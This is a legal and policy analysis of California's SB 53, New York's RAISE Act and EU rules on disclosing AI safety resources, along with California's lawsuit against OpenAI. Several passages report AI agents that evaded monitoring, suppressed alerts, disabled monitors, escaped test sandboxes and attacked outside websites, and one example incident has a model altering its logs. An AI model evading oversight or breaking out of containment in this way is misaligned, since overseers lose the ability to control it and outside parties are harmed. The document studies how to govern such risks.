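SB 53 does little to encourage companies to look for incidents. The 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, and the reporting rules do not require it to search for one. A company that saves money on monitoring will therefore tend to have fewer incidents to report. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation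 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A common monitoring standard would make developers' incident counts easier to compare. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs would burden smaller developers most and could protect OpenAI from competition.

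## Budgets, staffing and schedules: what no filing has to disclose

SB 53 does not require a company to disclose, in an incident report or any other filing, how many people monitor its AI agents or whether they have enough time and computing power to do it properly. A few provisions come close to covering resources, but a company can satisfy all of them without giving any figures.

### Each currency in the statute

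The definitions that AGORA reproduces set dollar thresholds for revenue and property damage, but a company does not have to report either figure about itself, or the share of revenue it spends on safety. The closest provision is the framework's topic on safeguards, where a developer describes how it applies them in light of its tests. A company could describe a monitor in detail without giving its cost or mentioning that it rejected a better one as too expensive.

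No filing has to include a headcount. The framework must describe "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", and a regulator could use the word "ensure" to question whether a company has enough staff, since three people could hardly ensure that a large company carries out dozens of tests. But a committee and a reporting line are governance practices too, and a company could describe both without saying how many people do the work. The transparency report must give the public a way to contact the developer, but this could be just an email address.

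SB 53 counts computing operations only to decide whether a model is a frontier model. The count includes fine-tuning, so it would cover training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but not testing the finished model or running a monitor. A developer does not have to publish the total or break it down. The closest requirement is to summarize the results of risk assessments. Those results often depend on how many attempts the company had enough computing power to give the model, but it can report them without disclosing that number.

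The only dates that SB 53 requires in a filing are a model's release date and the date of a critical safety incident. Release dates show how quickly one model followed another, but that interval doesn't limit how long testing took, because a company can test its next model while selling the current one. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its tests and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", which implies that some tests finish before the decision, though possibly only hours before.

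SB 53 comes closest to requiring disclosure of resources in its rule that a large developer must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". In ordinary English, that could include how many days the evaluators spent. OpenAI disclosed that Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, but not how long Irregular or SecureBio had, so it apparently does not think the act requires developers to report the duration. If a court disagreed, the act would already require some evidence about time, at least for outside testing.

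The act leaves independent assessments optional, although some summaries overstate what it requires. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists them among the things a framework must include. The act also encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports, but expressly does not require it.

### Two developers, one set of filings

Alder, an invented company, has 200 safety staff and tests each new model for eight weeks. Birch, also invented, has 40 safety staff and tests for two weeks. If everyone on both teams worked on the tests, Alder would put 1,600 person-weeks into each model, 20 times Birch's 80. Both companies could use the following sentences in the parts of their filings where resources would be most likely to come up.

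| Document | Sentence that Alder and Birch could both use |
|---|---|
| Framework: governance | "A safety committee oversees our testing and reports to the chief executive." |
| Framework: release decisions | "Before each release, the committee reviews the test results and decides whether our safeguards are adequate." |
| Framework: third parties | "We ask outside experts to test for catastrophic risks when we think they can add to our own work." |
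| Transparency report: assessments and results | "We tested the model for every risk in our framework. It did not reach any of our danger thresholds." |
| Transparency report: outside evaluators | "Two outside organizations tested the model before its release." |
| Internal-use summary | "We assessed the risk from our own use of the model and judged it to be low." |
| Incident report | "On May 4, a model we were using internally altered its logs to avoid our monitoring. We stopped it the same day." |

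The incident report would also have to explain why the event qualified, and the framework would have to cover its other topics, but Alder and Birch could use the same wording there too. Everything in the table could be true of both companies, and none of it is more evasive than ordinary corporate writing.

Both companies were equally likely to use this wording, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that Birch had shortened its tests to meet a launch date would still think so after reading everything it filed.

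Real filings are usually much longer than this, and OpenAI's system cards contain many details that would help to tell Alder from Birch. But companies can also start from the same text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template that draws mainly on European rules and secondarily on SB 53. Its summary refers to "commitments to resource allocation" without giving amounts, and Alder and Birch could both adopt that wording unchanged. METR left blanks for each company to fill in and warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

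Brookings asks whether transparency reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate". On resources, boilerplate could meet the requirements from the start.

The filings would differ if Alder's extra work turned up a problem. Suppose both models sabotage a task once in every 1,000 runs on average. If Alder runs the relevant test 3,000 times and Birch runs it 150 times, Alder has about a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and Birch has about a 14% chance. Alder would probably have to summarize an alarming result that Birch had missed, and a reader who didn't know the number of runs might conclude that Birch had the safer model.

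### What European regulators can see

The European Union has rules that address all four types of resource. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a recognized way to comply. The relevant part of the code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers "systemic risks". This category is broader than SB 53's catastrophic risks and also includes large-scale manipulation.

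The chapter requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing these risks. These resources, which include staff, money and computing power, must be "appropriate" to the risks. An appendix on testing requires that testers have enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their evaluations, and gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". Testers must also have adequate staffing and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Outside evaluators must have adequate time and resources too.

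Alder's eight weeks come to 40 business days and Birch's two weeks to 10, so Birch would need to justify spending less than the 20 days. It could argue that its methods were quick and well established, because the 20 days are an example and not a minimum. Apollo's three days with Astra also look short, but the comparison is rough because the 20 days include designing the tests and analyzing the results, some of which Apollo could have done without access to the model.

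The chapter also covers who makes the trade-offs. A company can show that it has divided responsibilities properly partly by having an executive who does not also run research or product development monitor risk management. SB 53 would let Birch's safety committee report to the head of product, as long as the framework described the arrangement accurately.

The company discloses information about resources in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must describe the "access and other resources" that internal and external testers received. It is due by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the company first submits an interim version and the office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company can redact only what national security laws require it to.

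The public is entitled to far less. Companies have to publish a summary of the report only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it can omit the resources. So although an official in Brussels could tell Alder from Birch, a European reader may be no better informed than a Californian one.

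Even the AI Office would not automatically learn a company's whole safety budget, because the Model Report only has to describe the resources of the testing teams. But companies must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and hand over that information on request. A decision to drop or shorten a test could well be one of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information, begin on August 2, 2026, a year after the underlying rules took effect.

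European incident reports are also more likely to reveal a neglected safeguard. They must eventually contain a root cause analysis covering any failure of the company's protections, whereas the four items SB 53 requires do not include a cause.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as going "far beyond current industry practices". Whether it works depends partly on the regulator's own resources, because a detailed account of Birch's testing would achieve little if nobody had time to read it. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and constantly had to meet urgent deadlines. They recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

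The Code may already be influencing what companies write for California. OpenAI's binding framework excuses it from updating a risk report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, and the Code contains the same exception in nearly the same words. SB 53 also requires a developer to describe how it incorporates international standards and industry best practices. If the Code counts as either, a developer's California framework should explain how it approaches the Code's provisions on resources, though the developer could probably say only that it takes the Code into account. Still, any company that describes its testers' resources for the AI Office could publish much the same description in California with little extra work.

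### New York's wider powers

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, starts from almost the same text as SB 53, with the same ten framework topics and the same list of contents for transparency reports. Neither list includes budgets, headcounts, computing power for safety work or the length of tests. Legislators in both states removed a requirement for third-party evaluations before the final version, in New York after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

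New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe how they approach it. The difference may matter, because Birch's single sentence about a safety committee would be harder to defend as a detailed description. But Birch could add the committee's membership and voting rules and still not mention that the testing team has 40 people.

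Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, listing their names, addresses, contacts and major owners. A privately held company must identify everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. It doesn't have to identify anyone who works on safety, unless they are one of its contacts. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the attorney general was setting up a team to enforce the law.

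New York could require these filings to cover resources more easily than California could. The new office may write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to require companies to disclose the dates on which outside testers had access to a model. The act introduces its examples of such requirements with "including but not limited to", though a company might still object that the office had gone beyond what legislators intended, because the examples concern incident information, protocols and sending frameworks to the office. SB 53 gives Cal OES a much narrower rulemaking power, which concerns which federal incident-reporting rules can replace California's.

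A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit AI companies' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A limit on a company's total computing power would not in itself reveal how much of it the company used for safety.

### Minimum staffing at nuclear plants

Section 50.54(m) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor regulations sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. A conventional plant with one reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other operators on site while the reactor is running, with one of the senior operators in the control room.

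This rule stops a plant's owner from saving money by running the night shift with one operator, so nobody has to detect that trade-off afterwards. An inspector can check the roster against the regulation without asking about the owner's motives or whether the saving was worth the risk.

The approach works because the posts are well defined and each operator holds a license. Most AI safety work is less standardized. Nobody licenses the people who test models for deception, and a regulator would struggle to justify a minimum of 40 testers over 30 or 60. The nearest equivalent to control room operators is probably the staff on call to stop an AI agent, and a regulator could reasonably require a minimum number for each shift. But OpenAI had people on call before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a minimum headcount would not have corrected their judgment when they advised on June 27 that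 the test did not need to stop.

The nuclear rule also covers only part of a plant's safety work. It does not set the maintenance budget or the number of engineers who study a new design, both of which involve trade-offs.

### OpenAI's announced pauses

Some of the best public evidence about schedules has come from company statements that SB 53 did not require. In August and September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed the pauses in training and internal work that followed the attack on Hugging Face, including the hold on its largest planned training run.

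These statements include what the company gave up and why, which the required filings usually lack. OpenAI gave up research time because it wanted stronger controls. The statements also give an investigator somewhere to start, because a real pause should leave traces in staff messages and in records of how the company's chips were used.

Companies choose which decisions to announce. Suppose a company considers pausing its work ten times in a year, pauses twice, and announces both pauses. The public doesn't learn of the eight decisions to continue, some of which may have been sensible. OpenAI did publish one decision to continue, the advice its staff gave on June 27, but only after the attack had made it hard to avoid publishing a full timeline.

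The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of speed for part of the summer of 2026, after a public failure. They are much weaker evidence of how it weighed the two that spring, before anyone outside the company was watching.

### Whether the law should require these figures

A company asked to disclose its safety resources would probably object first that competitors could use the information. The date testers received a finished model would show how quickly the company can take a model from training to sale. A sudden rise in the computing power set aside for tests might reveal that a much larger model was coming.

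This is a good reason not to publish the figures before a release, but a weaker one for keeping them from a regulator, because Cal OES already receives internal-use summaries in confidence and the AI Office sees Model Reports almost without redactions. Dates also lose much of their commercial value once the model is on sale. OpenAI told its rivals that its largest training run was on hold, which was surely more useful to them than knowing how many days Apollo had with Astra.

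A harder problem is deciding what counts as safety work. Suppose Alder reached its total of 200 by counting 40 people who test for catastrophic risks, 90 who train models to refuse harmful requests, and 70 who protect the company's networks and model weights. Birch also has 160 people doing the last two jobs, but it classes them as product and security staff and reports only its 40 testers. Both companies would then have 200 people doing the same work, and the gap between their reported totals would come entirely from how they classify staff.

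Safety budgets are open to creative accounting. A monitor that blocks hackers also protects paying customers, so a company could count it as either a safety cost or a product cost. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to disclose narrower facts than total safety spending, such as how many days outside testers had with a near-final version of the model and how many times the company ran each test that its release decision relied on.

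Spending is also a poor measure of safety. A company that automates its tests may need fewer people and less time to reach better results. Signatories to the European chapter agree in its opening principles that methods achieving equal or better safety more efficiently deserve credit. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, broke the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex in a tiny fraction of the time that OpenAI's own testers spent attacking its monitor.

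This would be a strong objection to ranking companies by their safety budgets. It has less force if the aim is to find trade-offs, because identifying one requires knowing what resources the company used and what it gave up. Comparing one company's releases over time would usually be most useful. If Alder went from eight weeks of testing to two, it might have found a faster method or been in a hurry, but readers would at least know to ask why.

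If companies have to publish a figure, they will also be tempted to improve it without improving the work. A company could leave a finished model untouched for 20 days and call it a testing period, or run a simple test thousands of times to increase its computing total. A published norm can also lead careful companies to do less. If regulators treated four weeks as enough, Alder's managers might ask why its testers needed eight.

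The European chapter partly addresses this problem by allowing a company to have its outside evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, instead of describing these itself. Evaluators have less reason than the company to exaggerate, although those who want to be hired again may hesitate to complain. According to the Astra card, Apollo thought its three-day evaluation window limited its conclusions. That judgment is more informative than the number of days alone, because three days might have been enough for a different test.

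The case for mandatory disclosure is therefore strongest for time, particularly the time that outside testers had, and weakest for total spending. A useful rule might require companies to disclose the dates of the testers' access, whether the testers thought it was long enough, and, if they did not, why the company gave them no more time. Few companies would voluntarily publish an unflattering answer, but under such a rule Birch might have to write that its testers had the model for four days and asked for ten, and that it refused because it had already announced the launch.

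## The ban on false or misleading statements

SB 53 rarely requires a company to disclose its safety resources, but it restricts what the company can say about them voluntarily. A developer would probably break the law if it announced that it had doubled the team that tests for catastrophic risks when it had hired nobody, even though the law didn't require it to mention the team.

### Two prohibitions and an exception

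The ban is in the same code section that sets out what frameworks and transparency reports must contain. It bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it handles them. Large frontier developers are also barred from making such a statement about how they have implemented their framework or whether they have complied with it. Both prohibitions exempt any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

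Fortune's February report on the Midas Project's complaint mentioned only the ban on misleading statements about compliance. The ban on misleading statements about risk is broader, because it also binds small developers and covers claims unrelated to a framework. But a large developer that falsely claimed to have finished the yearly review of its framework would break the compliance ban even if a court thought the claim had no bearing on catastrophic risk.

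Neither prohibition is limited to filings, so a company can break either one in a blog post, an interview or an answer to a legislator, as well as in a system card or a summary for Cal OES. It is less clear whose words count as the company's. A chief executive on a podcast almost certainly speaks for the company, while an engineer posting from a personal account may not.

The rule covers a narrow range of subjects. It does not apply to a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers or to a claim about a model below the computing threshold. A claim about resources may or may not be covered, depending on what it says. "We gave outside testers three weeks to check whether the model helps with biological weapons" is clearly about managing catastrophic risk. "We spend a fifth of our budget on safety" may not be, since the company could reply that it meant safety of every kind, including spam filtering.

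The exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a spokesperson says that every test finished before launch, and this turns out to be wrong. If she repeated what the head of testing had told her, and he had made an honest mistake, the exception probably applies. If she guessed, she may have been sincere, but guessing was not reasonable. If she knew that two tests were still running, she did not speak in good faith, even if what she said sounded plausible.

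In a large company, one employee may honestly make a statement that another knows is false. On July 5, for example, OpenAI's leaders for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board that their own responders had found. If one of those leaders had publicly denied that week that any agents were misusing internal services, the denial would have been sincere, but others at the company would have known it was false. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts. A court might well decide that it is unreasonable for a company to give such an assurance without asking its own responders.

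### Penalties and the September 2025 amendments

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the rule without facing a penalty under the act. The act also does not specify how to count violations. If a company repeated one false claim in ten interviews, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or ten.

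According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the good-faith exception was one of the September amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The exception is defensible because developers understand their own models imperfectly. Without it, a company could face a penalty for an honest report that later research proved wrong, and cautious companies might then publish less. But the exception also makes the rule harder to enforce, because whether a statement was honest and reasonable depends on what the company knew at the time, and the company holds most of that evidence. The act does not specify which side has to prove that a statement qualifies for the exception.

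The exception could also bring evidence of trade-offs into court. A company defending "our testing was adequate" as a reasonable statement might have to explain which tests it ran, how long they took and who thought they were enough.

### What makes a misstatement material

No court appears to have interpreted the rule. US securities law, which prohibits companies from misleading investors, is a useful analogy because courts have interpreted similar wording for decades. But a California court does not have to follow securities cases when interpreting SB 53, and might prefer the state's own consumer protection cases.

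Suppose Birch, the invented company that tests each new model for two weeks, cuts the testing of its latest model to four days to keep a launch date. Its framework requires eight evaluations before every release. Its chief executive tells an interviewer, "We test rigorously." Its transparency report includes the sentence "We completed all required evaluations" and does not mention the shortened test period.

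In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder votes, and extended it to buying and selling shares in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Courts usually treat vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, as immaterial, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it.

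"We test rigorously" is probably puffery. Nearly every developer would say it, and there is no agreed level of testing below which it becomes false. The statement would be riskier if the interviewer had just asked whether Birch shortened its tests to make the launch date, because listeners would then take the answer as a denial.

The statement "We completed all required evaluations" is much more specific. It would be false about something important if Birch had skipped its only evaluation for biological weapons. If Birch had skipped two of 300 questions because of a software fault, the statement would still be inaccurate, but a court might find the error too small to matter.

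The shortened test period would probably be important to anyone deciding how far to trust Birch's results, but that does not make Birch's silence unlawful. The court in *Basic* also wrote that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose, so a plaintiff has to identify either a duty or a statement that the silence made misleading.

Unlike securities law, SB 53 raises the question of whose judgment of importance counts. Securities law is concerned with investors, who decide whether to buy, sell or vote, but the readers of a safety report include customers, state officials and people who live near a power station that an AI agent could attack. The number of test runs might matter much more to an official at Cal OES than to a customer.

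Catastrophic risks are also unlikely in any given year, so a company might argue that a reasonable reader would ignore them. *Basic* suggests otherwise, because the court weighed the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. A one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 million, and most readers would want to know about it. Birch could reply that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so a very small chance may not count as one.

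### Opinions about safety

Much of what companies write about safety is opinion. They "believe" that a safeguard is sufficient or "judge" that a risk is low. The leading securities case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts with other companies complied with the law. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken illegal payments from drug manufacturers.

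The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, supports it with a false fact, or omits facts about how they formed it that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company need not disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement, because investors do not expect it to.

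Whether tests are "rigorous" is a matter of opinion. If Birch's chief executive thinks four days were enough, the statement is not false, even if most experts would disagree. It would be false if he had written to a colleague that the tests were rushed. It might also be misleading if he had never asked anyone how the tests went, because listeners would assume he had some basis for praising them.

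Whether the statement "We completed all required evaluations" is true can depend on the company's opinion of what was required. If Birch's framework lists eight evaluations by name, anyone with the records can check whether Birch completed them. If the framework calls for "appropriate" evaluations, Birch decides what it required, and the statement means little more than that Birch did what it thought was enough. OpenAI's February dispute with its critics was partly about whether the Preparedness Framework required certain safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

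*Omnicare* has little bearing on a company that does not mention its test period, because that company has not given an opinion. If Birch's report also includes the sentence "We consider our testing adequate," leaving out a written warning from the head of testing that four days were too few could make that opinion misleading. Leaving out a mild complaint from one tester probably would not.

OpenAI's answer to the Midas Project, that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53, closely resembles Omnicare's stated belief that its contracts were legal. A court following the *Omnicare* approach would ask whether OpenAI was confident and whether anyone had checked. The state could not win just by proving that OpenAI had misread its framework.

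Securities law may soon apply directly to some of these claims. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic filed an amended registration statement, which a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Four nonprofit groups cite it in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Omnicare* concerned opinions in a registration statement, so if Anthropic sells shares under this one, investors could use that precedent to challenge any misleading opinions about safety in it.

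### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur type that an international rule was about to restrict in shipping. Shareholders alleged that Macquarie had a duty to discuss this restriction in its reports and had failed to do so. The court held unanimously that pure omissions do not violate the part of the main securities fraud rule that the shareholders had relied on. That part covers untrue statements and half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but leave out something critical. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

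SB 53 prohibits a misleading "statement", so a court could easily read it the same way. On that reading, leaving the four days out of its report would not by itself put Birch in breach of the rule, but writing "Our standard test period is two weeks" without adding that this model had only four days would.

"We completed all required evaluations" is the hardest of the three examples to judge. Suppose Birch ran all eight evaluations, but ran each one 20 times instead of the usual 200. The sentence would be literally true. But readers who knew Birch's earlier reports might assume it had run the evaluations in the usual way, so the state could call the sentence a half-truth. Birch would answer that "completed" doesn't imply any particular number of runs. The state would have a much better case if Birch had promised 200 runs in its framework, because the sentence would then be false.

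"We test rigorously" is unlikely to be a half-truth by itself because it is too vague for the omitted fact to contradict, but that fact could contradict a more specific claim, such as "We test every model as rigorously as the last one."

A company can still break SB 53 by leaving out something the act requires, because the penalty clause separately covers a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. If Birch did not mention outside evaluators at all, the state could sue over an incomplete transparency report without proving that anybody was misled. The state could not do the same if Birch left out the length of the tests, because the act does not clearly require a company to disclose it.

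Birch's safest course is therefore to avoid specific claims about testing time. The informative sentence is the riskier of its two public sentences.

### What California alleges against OpenAI

The lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, 2026 is largely about misleading statements. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products. In particular, he alleges that OpenAI gave assurances that:

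- it ran its experimental testing sessions under strict control and with constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- its sandboxes were strong enough to prevent the models from breaking out and causing damage

In truth, Bonta writes, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

Bonta paraphrases these assurances in his opening paragraphs, and their exact wording could matter a lot. "Constant oversight" is a specific claim, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its automated monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. "Robust" is closer to "rigorous", and OpenAI could defend it as opinion or puffery.

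Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own later publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he cites an early October announcement in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research published a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These publications are good evidence that the monitoring had serious weaknesses, but weaker evidence that OpenAI knew about them when it gave its earlier assurances.

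The number of incidents may be a better example of a half-truth. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. OpenAI misled people if it presented the 27 as a full list, but the gap may have been innocent if it presented them as the most serious cases or as those it had finished investigating.

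Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to build the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. This resembles an SB 53 claim, because the act requires large developers to follow their frameworks and not to mislead people about whether they do. OpenAI would presumably answer that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary.

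### The claim that growth came before safety

Bonta accuses OpenAI of a safety resource trade-off when he blames the attack on a culture that favored growth over safety. He repeated the accusation in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

In his opening paragraphs, Bonta infers this motive mainly from two of OpenAI's decisions. The company continued its experiments after signs that agents had escaped, and it removed safeguards from experimental models while keeping them on public ones. But both decisions could have other explanations, such as misjudging the danger or wanting to measure the models' full ability. Bonta would need internal messages or budgets to prove that OpenAI made them to grow faster.

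Bonta may be able to win on the misleading statements without proving a trade-off. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state can prove a statement fraudulent by showing that it was likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove the company's intent or motive.

The claim that OpenAI acted unfairly is more likely to produce evidence about resources. Vinyas (2026) summarizes the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and describes the alleged unfair practice as developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. In *Motors, Inc. v. Times Mirror Co.* (1980), a California appeals court held that courts must judge whether a practice is unfair by weighing its effect on the victim against the business's "reasons, justifications and motives". Other California courts have used narrower tests. If the San Francisco court uses the balancing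 test, OpenAI may want to explain what better safeguards would have cost, and Bonta will want to see the company's records of that cost.

Bonta also argues that the burden fell on other people. The California Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), states that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. If OpenAI did save money or time by leaving its agents unmonitored, Hugging Face and other targets dealt with some of the consequences.

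### The relief sought and OpenAI's reply

The complaint asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unfair practices and remedy the public nuisance. It also seeks restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, Xinhua reports. Vinyas adds legal fees to the list and describes the requested orders as "somewhat underspecified". Some other states suing OpenAI have made more precise requests, ranging from rules on disclosing incidents to a halt in developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

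OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that California appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behavior, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He added that the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

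Other companies have had similar failures, such as Anthropic's four break-ins. These may help OpenAI argue that the danger was hard to foresee, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI described its own monitoring accurately before July. In the remarks Boone quotes, Pusateri mostly describes what OpenAI did afterward and does not defend any particular earlier statement.

### Why the suit uses older laws

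The complaint does not cite SB 53 on its first page, and the body does not seem to add an SB 53 claim. Vinyas lists the violations Bonta alleges, all under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Bonta does not appear to have explained publicly why he relied on those laws instead of SB 53.

One possible explanation is that SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reported two months before the lawsuit in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But the false-statement rule applies whether or not an incident is reportable. Bonta could have argued that OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and monitors were statements about managing catastrophic risk, since the act lists a model evading its developer's control as one such risk. OpenAI could have replied that it was describing ordinary security. SB 53 also does not apply to anything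 OpenAI said before January 2026.

The older laws also have practical advantages. The Unfair Competition Law lacks SB 53's exception for sincere and reasonable statements, so such a statement can still violate it if it was likely to deceive people. It also allows a court to order a company to change its practices, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

The older law's penalties are small per violation but can add up. At $2,500 for each of two defendants, 200 violations would come to $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. California courts sometimes find a very large number of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

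Bonta could still try to add a claim under SB 53's false-statement rule to the existing case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and California courts have long let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes. OpenAI might object that the legislature meant SB 53's own penalty to be the only one.

Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, so the nonprofits that sued the five developers had fewer options. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote the companies' warnings as accurate, whereas Bonta quotes OpenAI's reassurances as deceptive. They cite, for example, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and argue that companies which believe such things have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Such a frank warning would be unlikely to break SB 53's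 rule, but plaintiffs can still use it as evidence against the company that gave it.

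## How much the ban adds to a filing's weight as evidence

SB 53's ban on false statements has almost no effect on whether a court would look at a filing. It can affect how far anyone should believe the filing, but only if companies fear the consequences of lying and have to address safety resource trade-offs at all.

### Whether a court would admit a filing

The main obstacle to using a document in court is the hearsay rule. *People v. Doud* (2011), a California appeals case excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, defines hearsay as a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof that it is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement.

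The hearsay rule has an exception for a company's own statements when they are offered against it, even if they are not confessions. The exception is in section 1220 of California's Evidence Code, reproduced in Justia's *CA Ev Code § 1220* (2024). If Birch, the invented company that cut its testing to four days, wrote in its report that it tested the model from May 4 to May 7, the attorney general could use that sentence to prove the dates.

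*Exception—Party's own admission*, a chapter on California evidence law, explains that the hearsay exception for a party's own statements is fair because the party is available to explain or deny them. Federal courts also admit these statements, but they class them as non-hearsay instead of making an exception. The federal rule would matter if investors sued an AI company in federal court over its safety claims.

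The other side may also have to show that whoever spoke for the company had authority to do so. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1222* covers statements by someone the party authorized to speak on the subject. OpenAI could hardly deny that it authorized its own system card. A judge may also exclude a statement if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

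Section 1220 does not cover a company's use of its own report in its defense. To prove that it tested its model properly, Birch would usually have to call the people who ran the tests, and the state could cross-examine them. Birch might try the separate exception for business records, but it would have to satisfy the judge that the document was prepared in a way that made it trustworthy. That is easier to show for a test log than for a report written for the public on launch day.

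In a case about false statements, the state often doesn't need section 1220's hearsay exception either. The Attorney General of California cites OpenAI's assurances about robust monitoring to show that the company gave them and that they were misleading. They are not hearsay because he isn't offering them as true. He does need the exception for OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, because he is offering that statement as true.

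None of this depends on SB 53. California enacted section 1220 in 1965, and it applies to blog posts as much as to transparency reports. SB 53 mainly gives plaintiffs more statements to use, including some on subjects companies might have preferred to avoid.

### Confidential filings in a lawsuit

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests under a provision that Counsel Stack reproduces. The exemption does not settle whether someone in a lawsuit could obtain them through discovery, which lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and from outsiders. The records law leaves "the rights of litigants" in discovery unchanged, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 7920.200*.

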